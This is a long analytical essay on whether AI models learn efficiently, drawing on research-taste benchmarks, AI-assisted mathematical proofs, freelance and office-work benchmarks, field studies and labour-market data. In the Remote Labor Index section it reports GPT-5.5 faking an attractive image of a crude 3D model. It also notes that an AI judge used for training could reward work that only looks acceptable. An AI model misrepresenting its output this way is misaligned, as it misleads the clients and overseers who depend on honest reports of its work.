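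However, eight is a small number of tasks, and an advantage in small experiments may not carry over to runs that occupy a large share of a company's chips. The result also doesn't show that Opus 5.5 learns more from each experiment than an expert does. A model that has read thousands of papers on training neural networks can skip experiments whose results it can guess. In Chollet's formula this would count as prior knowledge rather than efficient learning, but it saves just as many experiments.

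Models have done worse when they had to judge ideas without trying them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other experienced researchers. With 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. But people found the task hard too. The researchers' agreement rate was 53 per cent before they discussed their disagreements and dropped the judgements they felt unsure about.

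Models may be good at research when results come back quickly but poor at predicting those results. *TASTE* and *TasteVal* don't establish this, because they used different models and fields. If this is true, much depends on how long stored judgement stays useful, which nobody knows. A comment in *Research is exploration* argues that research taste loses value as the frontier moves, so reading every textbook and expert interview gives a model only a one-time boost. After that, the model has to refresh its taste from new results, and sample efficiency matters again.

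### Software that an agent can check

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt considers how far models can go when they can check their own work, looking at software jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected models to manage jobs of this kind about four times as long as those in METR's tests, but he now thinks the factor is around 20 and could be well over 100. He estimated that the jobs models would finish half the time in March 2026 would take a person somewhere between a month and several years. The jobs they would finish nine times out of ten were much shorter.

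He set agents to work on two projects that might take people 3 to 30 years of labour. After he had spent an hour or two writing guidance, they worked almost entirely by themselves. On each project they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the resulting programs matched or beat a commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs, missing features and poor code. These are one person's estimates from a handful of projects he doesn't identify. They show that agents can do jobs of this size, but not how often agents would succeed.

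The agents did much worse on a hard problem in AI research, where they had to improve something that people had already optimised. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They were bad at finding ideas and at choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Greenblatt's explanation for the difference is that an agent can write a set of tests for a program, run them after every change and keep fixing whatever fails. This changes the earlier calculation about accumulating errors, which gave an agent with one mistake per thousand steps a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 5,000. If its tests catch 99 out of 100 mistakes in time, only one step in 100,000 leaves a lasting error, and its chance becomes

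(1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ 95 per cent.

Easy checks also help during training, since developers can reward a model automatically. Greenblatt thinks they help more when the agent can use them while it works. If only the developers can check a task, he expects the agent to perform much closer to how it does on tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

He thinks rather little AI research is of the easy kind, which would include writing a fast version of an already specified experiment or building internal tools. Most other research involves expensive runs or takes judgement to interpret. Yet he also thinks much current progress comes from fairly uninspired work, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed it up a good deal. He guessed that AI was at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best experts. *TasteVal* appeared later the same year, and on its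 small sample of tasks Opus 5.5 had already done better than his guess implied.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Mathematicians can check a whole proof by computer by writing it in Lean, a programming language that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. Two results from autumn 2026 show what AI can do with this kind of check.

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the commonest operations in computing. The school method needs eight multiplications for a pair of 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. One entry of the answer, for example, should be a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, and Strassen gets it from two products:

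(a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ + a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) = a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁.

He saves a multiplication by using both products again in another entry. The same method works on large matrices by cutting each one into four blocks, treating the blocks as numbers, and repeating the method to multiply the blocks. Doubling the size n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the number of operations grows like n^2.81 instead of n^3.

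The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as a power of n, and the exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. The exponent is 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2. Decades of work had brought the best known figure to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, and on 24 November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier recounted that month. Outside researchers have since proved the October result for themselves. For matrices with a million rows, going from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the number of operations about fivefold, ignoring constant factors, which may be enormous.

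Search with automatic checking can find methods like the faster one. A computer can test any proposed method by expanding the algebra, as above, and score it by the number of multiplications. Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found new methods for small matrices this way in 2022. The proof that nothing beats 9/4 is harder to explain as the result of such a search, because it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Lean can confirm such a proof once it is complete, but it can't identify which unfinished arguments are worth pursuing.

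Recalling the answer doesn't explain either half. A model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove that the exponent was 2. It could still have taken every technique it used from the literature.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected frequency. A standard formula predicts 455,055,614 primes below ten billion, about 3,100 more than the actual count of 455,052,511. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number being counted up to, and the square root of ten billion is 100,000. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that depended on the hypothesis being true.

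Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about the zeros of the zeta function. Apart from some that are easy to find, these zeros all lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and he thought it very likely that their real part was always exactly 1/2. Each zero in the strip adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows like x^σ, where σ is the zero's real part.

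On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean code with no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports checking all 175,187 files and finding no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

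*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate shows that a weighted sum over prime powers never rises much above √x on certain long ranges, from Y to Y^1.5 with Y as large as one likes. The first of the other steps uses this bound to rule out zeros with real part greater than 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add a wave to the sum that grows like x^0.6 and eventually exceeds an upper bound of, say, x^0.55. The wave would be 10 times the bound at x = 10^20 and 100 times the bound at 10^40. An upper bound is enough because the wave goes up as well as down. The second step uses the zeta function's symmetry, which pairs any zero to the left of 1/2 with one to the right, so there are none to the left either.

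The hard estimate descends from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To limit the number of solutions N to an equation, one builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, m times over. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

N × m ≤ D, or N ≤ D / m.

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there are at most 100 solutions. But repeated zeros involve differentiation, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary sense.

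*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account of how they got round this. Alpöge had been combining two ideas, one of them new and surprising in itself, in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the full problem. This led to chains of theta lifts, an existing tool that turns one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would serve as one repetition. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for a sum running up to X, or a million lifts for a sum up to a trillion. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians most, and that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

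Most of what the argument uses was therefore already known. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The new part seems to be a few ideas from the simplified setting, the long chain of lifts, and a great deal of work to make the known tools fit together. Those ideas came from both people and Claude, and the credit probably can't be divided exactly.

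Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in March Terence Tao thought proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. In October Tao said that a proof was still beyond AI. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He found some evidence for Tao's other possibility, a new connection, by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another. Both figures were higher than for any of the other four proofs, three of which people had found.

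Zador is not a mathematician, and software did the sorting, using the names of files and results. The original proof also contained much unnecessary material. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1 per cent of the original length. A count of fields in the shorter version might be quite different.

### Knowledge or cheap checking

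These proofs may be evidence that stored knowledge and long reasoning let a model produce results well beyond its training data. No document contained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Mowshowitz notes that just before the announcement, forecasters expected one around 2035. Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through possible moves. But blind search could not find a long proof, because ten plausible options at each of 100 steps give 10^100 paths. The model must have some way to rule out nearly all of them, and its knowledge of the literature is an obvious candidate. No one person knows every relevant field well, so a model's breadth can do a lot to make up for slow learning.

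The rival explanation is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. In a search with 100 steps and 10 options at each, a system that finds out only at the end whether it was right may need 10^100 attempts. If it can check each step before going on, it needs at most 10 × 100 = 1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Greenblatt's software projects also fit this explanation. If it is correct, the proofs are weak evidence about fields where a test takes months or experts disagree about the result.

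The arithmetic makes checking look more powerful than it is. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but most true statements are useless for the proof at hand, so someone has to judge which ones will help. Alpöge supplied part of that judgement for the Riemann hypothesis over months of work. By contrast, Torres reports from Quanta Magazine's coverage that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So models don't need an expert guide on some open problems, though they may still need one on the hardest.

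Not all the checking depends on Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft, which an expert had been reading for months. A model that can find flaws in ordinary mathematical prose may also be able to find them in other careful arguments, which would widen the range of work that is easy to check. It would not help where the reasoning is fine but facts are missing.

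A formal check also covers only what somebody has formalised. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem in Lean still holds, but readers can't use the Lean proof to confirm that the written one is correct.

Many mathematicians object that such proofs miss the point of their subject. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said after the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede would not call something a proof unless people could share it, follow it and learn from it. This dispute is about the purpose of mathematics and has little to do with economic growth.

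Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that nobody can work out which answers they need without understanding the subject, so a supply of answers alone won't keep research moving. This is a good reason to doubt that the number of theorems proved measures a field's progress. It is a weaker reason to expect a slowdown, because understanding may follow a proof fairly quickly. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had already made sense of the proof of a weaker statement that AI found earlier in the autumn.

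Work on the full proof has started in the same way. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms. It doesn't prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves one arithmetic bound to be filled in. Both are missing a central part of the hard estimate, so people understand how the proof is organised better than why it works.

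### Whether long reasoning is a kind of learning

Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result based on Stepanov's method, to 16 November. During those 41 days Claude used facts about the problem that nobody had known at the start. If its weights stayed fixed, it had to keep everything it found out in its input or in files.

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that a research version of Claude, when asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, had failed to resolve it but had produced a new result about the zeta function. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Anthropic also released an annotated record of part of the work. The agent did its visible thinking in files of notes and draft proofs, and other copies of Claude acted as referees.

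There is a good case for calling this rapid learning. After proving a lemma once, an agent can use it the next day and build on it in ways that no training example demonstrated. A mathematician who did the same would say she had learned a lot about the problem. This learning also accumulates as long as the agent writes down what matters, whereas in-context learning usually doesn't. Notes work well in mathematics because a correct lemma stays correct and includes the exact conditions under which it applies. In the continual-learning benchmarks, agents had problems with notes that were wrong or out of date.

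But everything Claude worked out in those weeks followed from things it could already look up or derive, so it needed no new facts about the world. The biologist's laboratory is different, because reasoning can't show how its slides look under the microscope. Lampinen and colleagues found that models can improve by working out what follows from their training articles, and a long proof is a far more ambitious case of the same thing. Long reasoning therefore seems to substitute for sample efficiency only when the missing knowledge follows from what the model already has. Much of AI research lies in between, since somebody has to run the experiments but a model can reason at length about each one.

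It is also unclear how much of the skill an agent gains on one problem carries over to the next. A mathematician who had spent six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis would be better at the next problem in number theory. An agent would start the next problem with its old notes if someone provided them, and the published proof will probably be included in the training data of later models. Learning through training data is slow by human standards, but every copy of those later models would benefit.

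### A model from 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of invention in which an AI model could not simply recall the answer. Developers would train the model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal reported the proposal in October 2026 as part of his account of what artificial general intelligence should be able to do.

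Many of the ideas behind general relativity were available by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and argued in 1907 that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. Riemann had worked out a geometry of curved spaces half a century before, and Italian mathematicians had since developed the tools for calculating with it. Einstein didn't know this geometry well and learned it from his friend Marcel Grossmann. A model trained on the whole literature would have had this geometry available, so its breadth of knowledge would help here as it did with the Riemann hypothesis.

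There was even something to check the answer against. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. (A second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In general relativity the extra shift per orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, and a and e the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this gives 5.0 × 10^−7 radians, and 415 orbits a century bring it to 43 seconds.

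Matching one number is a very weak check, however. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that Newton's theory would fit Mercury's orbit if gravity weakened with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. A system that only proposed formulas and tested them against Mercury could easily have stopped there. Einstein had other reasons to want a new theory, above all that Newton's gravity acts instantly, which conflicts with special relativity. The test differs from the recent proofs because the model from 1911 would have to work out for itself what a good theory should look like, whereas Riemann had written down the statement to prove in 1859. The ease of checking answers would therefore be a poor explanation if the model succeeded.

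Researchers have begun to train models on old text, but at too small a scale for this to be a fair test. Ranke-4B, a family of small models from a group at the University of Zurich, includes one trained on 80 billion tokens of data ending in 1913. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They showed it examples of programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after its data end, and asked it to write others. It solved a few problems, mostly with very short programs or small changes to the examples. For example, when given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

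That is a real but tiny case of adapting to something outside the training distribution. But 260 billion tokens are less than 2 per cent of the 15 trillion that some modern models train on, so if talkie's counterpart from 1911 failed to find general relativity, the lack of data would be enough to explain it. Developers could make up the difference by having a current model write trillions of tokens in the style of 1911. But the current model's training data includes Einstein's later ideas, and it would be very hard to make sure that none of them had slipped into the text.

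## Evidence from ordinary work and the economy

Cotra's 2020 forecast described a second route to transformation, in which AI takes over so many jobs that large parts of the economy run at machine speed. Few of these jobs have a tool like Lean to check each step, and many depend on knowing a particular firm or client. Two benchmarks built from paid work measure how well models do when someone gives them that knowledge.

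### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers bought the finished work from the freelancers, mostly through Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, music and data analysis, and took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce what the client ordered. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team.

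In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter that covered the results in July, puts the top score at 16.1 per cent. Part of the rise probably comes from a better setup, since agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises their drafts. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

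Most of the failures had little to do with learning how a particular workplace operates. At launch, evaluators judged nearly half of the agents' work to be of poor quality and more than a third incomplete. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when they have to look at it or play it. In the newer tests, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom, then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. The low scores therefore only weakly support Patel's claim that models fail because they lack firm-specific knowledge.

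They do suggest that central training will be harder for this kind of work than for programming. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. A developer who used such a judge to reward a model in training would risk teaching the model to produce work that looks acceptable but isn't.

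*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, sampled a broader range of work. It covered 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and estate agents. These were the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5 per cent of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. These experts agreed with one another only 71 per cent of the time.

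When GDPval came out, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI. In the same month the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4 per cent. The main reason for the gap is probably that GDPval tasks mostly involve text and office documents, which models handle much better than the animation and 3D design in the Remote Labor Index.

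| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 finished freelance projects | 1,320 tasks that experts devised |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Test of success | Would a client accept it? | Is it as good as a professional's? |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
| Best score in July 2026 | 15.8% | – |

Models do worse on longer tasks in GDPval, as they do in METR's software tests, but on the Remote Labor Index their success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer. Most models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, yet a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A 12-hour time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to how models will do on other work that takes people 12 hours.

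### What a full brief leaves out

Suppose someone turned the accountant's job into a GDPval task. The expert who wrote it would attach the list of ledger codes and mention that the manager wants the total before the explanation. The model would have to use this information but would not have to discover that it mattered, because the expert would already have done that learning. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also left out work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, private software or conversations with other people.

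One experiment cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the context. This result would be expected if detailed prompts hide a real difficulty. But a person new to the firm would also do worse with a shorter prompt, and the experiment included no such person for comparison. It also didn't test whether GPT-5 would have needed less help the tenth time it did a task.

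The Remote Labor Index gives the model just as complete a brief, but this distorts the work less, because a freelancer is an outsider and the client has to explain the job anyway. Brand and Burnham make the same point, and add that people in offices usually work with several applications, many files and a firm's general policies at once. Real freelancers can ask questions, though, and the agents could not. The Remote Labor Index is therefore fairly realistic about work in which knowing the workplace matters least. GDPval covers many jobs in which that knowledge matters a great deal, but it gives the model most of it. A perfect score on either benchmark would not weaken Patel's argument about employees.

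A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, sets tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and hides the relevant documents among irrelevant ones. The best model scored 30 per cent in February 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the information it needs in an unfamiliar office, which is part of what a new employee does, but not whether the model would be any better at this after six months. The tasks were also deliberately made hard for models.

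The figures in Patwardhan and colleagues make it possible to estimate what supplying the context costs. An expert needs H = 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5 needs M = 4.5 minutes, and checking its work takes the expert R = 109 minutes. If the expert redoes the task whenever the model's work isn't good enough, and w is the share that is, the average task takes

M + R + (1 − w) × H.

With GPT-5's success rate of 39 per cent, that comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. The work therefore goes only 1.12 times as fast, although the model alone is 90 times as fast as the expert. This assumes a good brief already exists. If the expert has to spend an hour writing one, the gain disappears.

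| Success rate | Speed with a brief at hand | Speed if the brief takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.1 times | 0.96 times |
| 74% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 3.6 times | 2.3 times |

An assistant that remembered what it had learned about the firm would save most of that hour after the first few tasks. It might also save some of the checking, because employers usually stop checking all of an employee's work once they know what that person tends to get wrong. This could matter because even a model that never failed would make the expert less than four times as fast while she still had to inspect everything it did (bottom row).

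### Newcomers and experienced workers

If models mainly lack knowledge of the workplace, they should help people who also lack it more than people who have it. Several field studies compare the two groups. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer service agents at a software firm as it gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced agents gained about 30 per cent, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool.

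The firm didn't assign the tool at random, but introduced it gradually, which made it possible to compare similar agents with and without it. A further complication is that developers had trained the tool on the firm's own past conversations, with attention to what its best agents did. The tool therefore did contain knowledge of this workplace, including some that the best agents might have struggled to write down. In the cost model, this central training is worth paying for because thousands of people at the firm need the same skill, whereas the biologist's laboratory has far fewer people.

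Randomised trials with programmers found something similar. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who got an AI coding assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. Those newer to their company gained more.

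In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 per cent longer when they could, although they had expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had. METR listed the developers' familiarity with their projects and the AI's lack of information about unwritten conventions in the code among the likely reasons for the slowdown.

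The pattern fits Patel's view, but experienced people may simply be better at the work, so that a mediocre assistant has less to offer them at any employer. In METR's trial, however, AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. General ability can't explain that difference, because the comparison is within the same small group of experts. Still, the trial had only 16 developers, and one who can fix a familiar problem in ten minutes loses proportionally more time by stopping to write instructions.

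Newer models have probably reversed the main result. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, it estimated that the developers who returned took 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no change. METR thought the estimate unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment, which would make AI look less useful than it was. If the later figure is roughly right, models became helpful to people who knew their projects very well, even though the models did not learn on the job as a colleague does.

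Studies without a proper comparison are harder to interpret. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a report from the analytics company ActivTrak in which people who used AI worked 90 minutes more a day than people who didn't. AI may create extra work, or people with too much work may turn to AI.

### Missing jobs and layoffs

The same division between newcomers and experienced workers appears in employment. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports an August 2026 Stanford finding that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent below where it would otherwise have been. An employer who can't give a model several months of experience might still use it to replace people who don't have it yet. But firms also cut back on trainees first when they expect a bad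 year, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

The largest estimate of the effect on jobs comes from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which a former US commerce secretary co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes the report. It projects that if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, this is mostly because firms hired fewer people, not because they dismissed workers.

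The estimate depends heavily on the trend. A shortfall of 1.5 million is about 4.5 per cent, and there would be one that large by now if growth had been two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower than before 2020, for any reason. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is better evidence that AI is a cause, although the difference is small.

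Goldman Sachs instead counts layoffs that companies have blamed on AI, which totalled 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out people whom firms never hired and jobs that disappeared when somebody left, and it depends on what companies choose to announce. In a separate count, Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Models did not become worse at replacing people over the summer, so these figures must partly reflect changes in how employers explain their decisions.

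Goldman's statistical model, which tries to include jobs that firms never filled, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June in industries affected by AI. To replace half of the 31.9 million white-collar workers in ten years, AI would have to eliminate about 133,000 jobs a month, 12 times as many. The largest measurable effect on employment so far is an increase in construction work connected with data centres, which employs about 319,000 more people than the usual trend would predict.

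### Growth compared with the tenfold standard

Growth figures show no sign of transformation in Cotra's sense. The world economy is still growing by about 3 per cent a year, a tenth of what that standard requires. In the United States, output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year on average since the 1940s, and much of AI's contribution to growth so far has come from building the hardware it runs on. Lichtenberg reports that annual investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1 per cent of the economy. Spread over four years, that is about half a percentage point of growth a year, and less after subtracting imported chips. This spending raises output even if the finished data centres never make anyone more productive.

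The gains in the field studies would not be enough to produce sustained growth of 30 per cent a year either. Suppose AI made every worker 15 per cent more productive within a year, as it did for the customer service agents. The economy would grow by about 19 per cent that year and then go back to 3 per cent. Sustaining 30 per cent growth would require a larger productivity gain than this every year.

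None of this shows that slow learning is the obstacle. A rough formula for the effect of AI on output is

gain = share of firms that use it × share of their work it helps with × saving on that work.

Lichtenberg reports that 25 per cent of US workplaces now use AI. If it helps with a tenth of the work there and saves a fifth of the cost of that work, the gain is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.5 per cent. Slow learning could reduce any of the three factors. A firm might reject a model that doesn't know its routines, use it only for tasks that are easy to explain, or lose most of the saving to briefing the model and checking its work. But privacy law, a cautious manager, or a model that can't read a floor plan could also reduce the gain, and we couldn't tell from the national total which of these was the cause.

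Job losses are ambiguous for a different reason, which is that AI may not have caused them. If AI is already replacing office workers, it is doing so without learning as people do, which would count against Patel. But if firms have stopped hiring because of interest rates, the missing jobs are not evidence about AI. Job figures also reflect the past, and Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly because adoption and growth lag behind what a technology can do, by decades in the case of electricity.

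### Slow organisations or slow learners

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. An AI that learned as fast as the best human chemist would have to wait for the same trials. They treat such obstacles as things to reform, and ask, for instance, whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

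The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with the electrification of factories. Owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after firms had redesigned their buildings and working methods around what electricity made possible. The comparison is relevant to the question of learning because electric motors cannot learn, yet they contributed to an industrial revolution once people rebuilt factories to suit them.

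The comparison also suggests that the two explanations are linked, because firms have to reorganise more when models learn slowly. A model that learned a firm's habits as the accountant does could take over a post without other changes, but one that can't requires the firm to write down its procedures, tidy its files and divide the work differently. Patel's point about skilled immigrants, who fit into unfamiliar firms quickly, is strongest here, but it doesn't apply to delays like clinical trials, which would hold up even a fast learner.

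Kapoor and colleagues do not attribute everything to organisations. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that agents wrote. That is a limit of the models, though it could be a limit of judgement rather than learning.

An experiment inside a large firm could separate the explanations better than any national statistic. The firm would give the same model to a few hundred similar teams. In a randomly chosen half, the agent would keep what it learned from week to week, and in the rest it would start afresh every morning. Half the teams in each group would also reorganise their work around the agent. If the main obstacle is that AI doesn't learn on the job, the teams whose agents remember should pull further ahead each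 month, even if they haven't reorganised. If the main obstacle is how work is organised, memory should make little difference and the reorganised teams should lead from early on. The field studies above can't test this because they varied only whether people had AI, not whether it kept what it learned.

A finding of no difference would be hard to interpret, because current agents often keep notes that are wrong or out of date, and a better memory might have helped. To address this, the firm could add teams in which an experienced employee answers every question the agent asks about the workplace. This would be far too expensive for routine use, but it would show roughly how much perfect knowledge of the firm is worth. If output in those teams hardly rose, a lack of such knowledge could not be what was holding the agents back.

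## What researchers and forecasters expect

Expert judgement is weaker evidence than experiments or economic data, because most experts are interpreting the same results as everyone else, and many work for companies whose strategy assumes one answer. But some have trained the largest models and know of unpublished results. Three prominent researchers discussed learning at length on Patel's podcast between October 2025 and February 2026 and reached different conclusions. Most other forecasts give a date without addressing learning.

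### The view that models lack something

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks poor generalisation is the most basic fault of current models. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he compares a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He thinks the second student will probably have the better career. Models, in his view, are like the first student, only more so, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects developers also choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which could explain why models score so well on tests but have had much less effect on the economy.

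Evolution may explain why people learn some things quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but evolution shaped eyesight and coordination long before there were cars. Sutskever points out that mathematics and programming are too recent for this explanation, yet people learn them reliably too. He concludes that people probably have a better general method of learning. This is a reasonable inference, though people may rely on older abilities, such as a sense of space, to learn mathematics. He has ideas about the method but said he couldn't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them.

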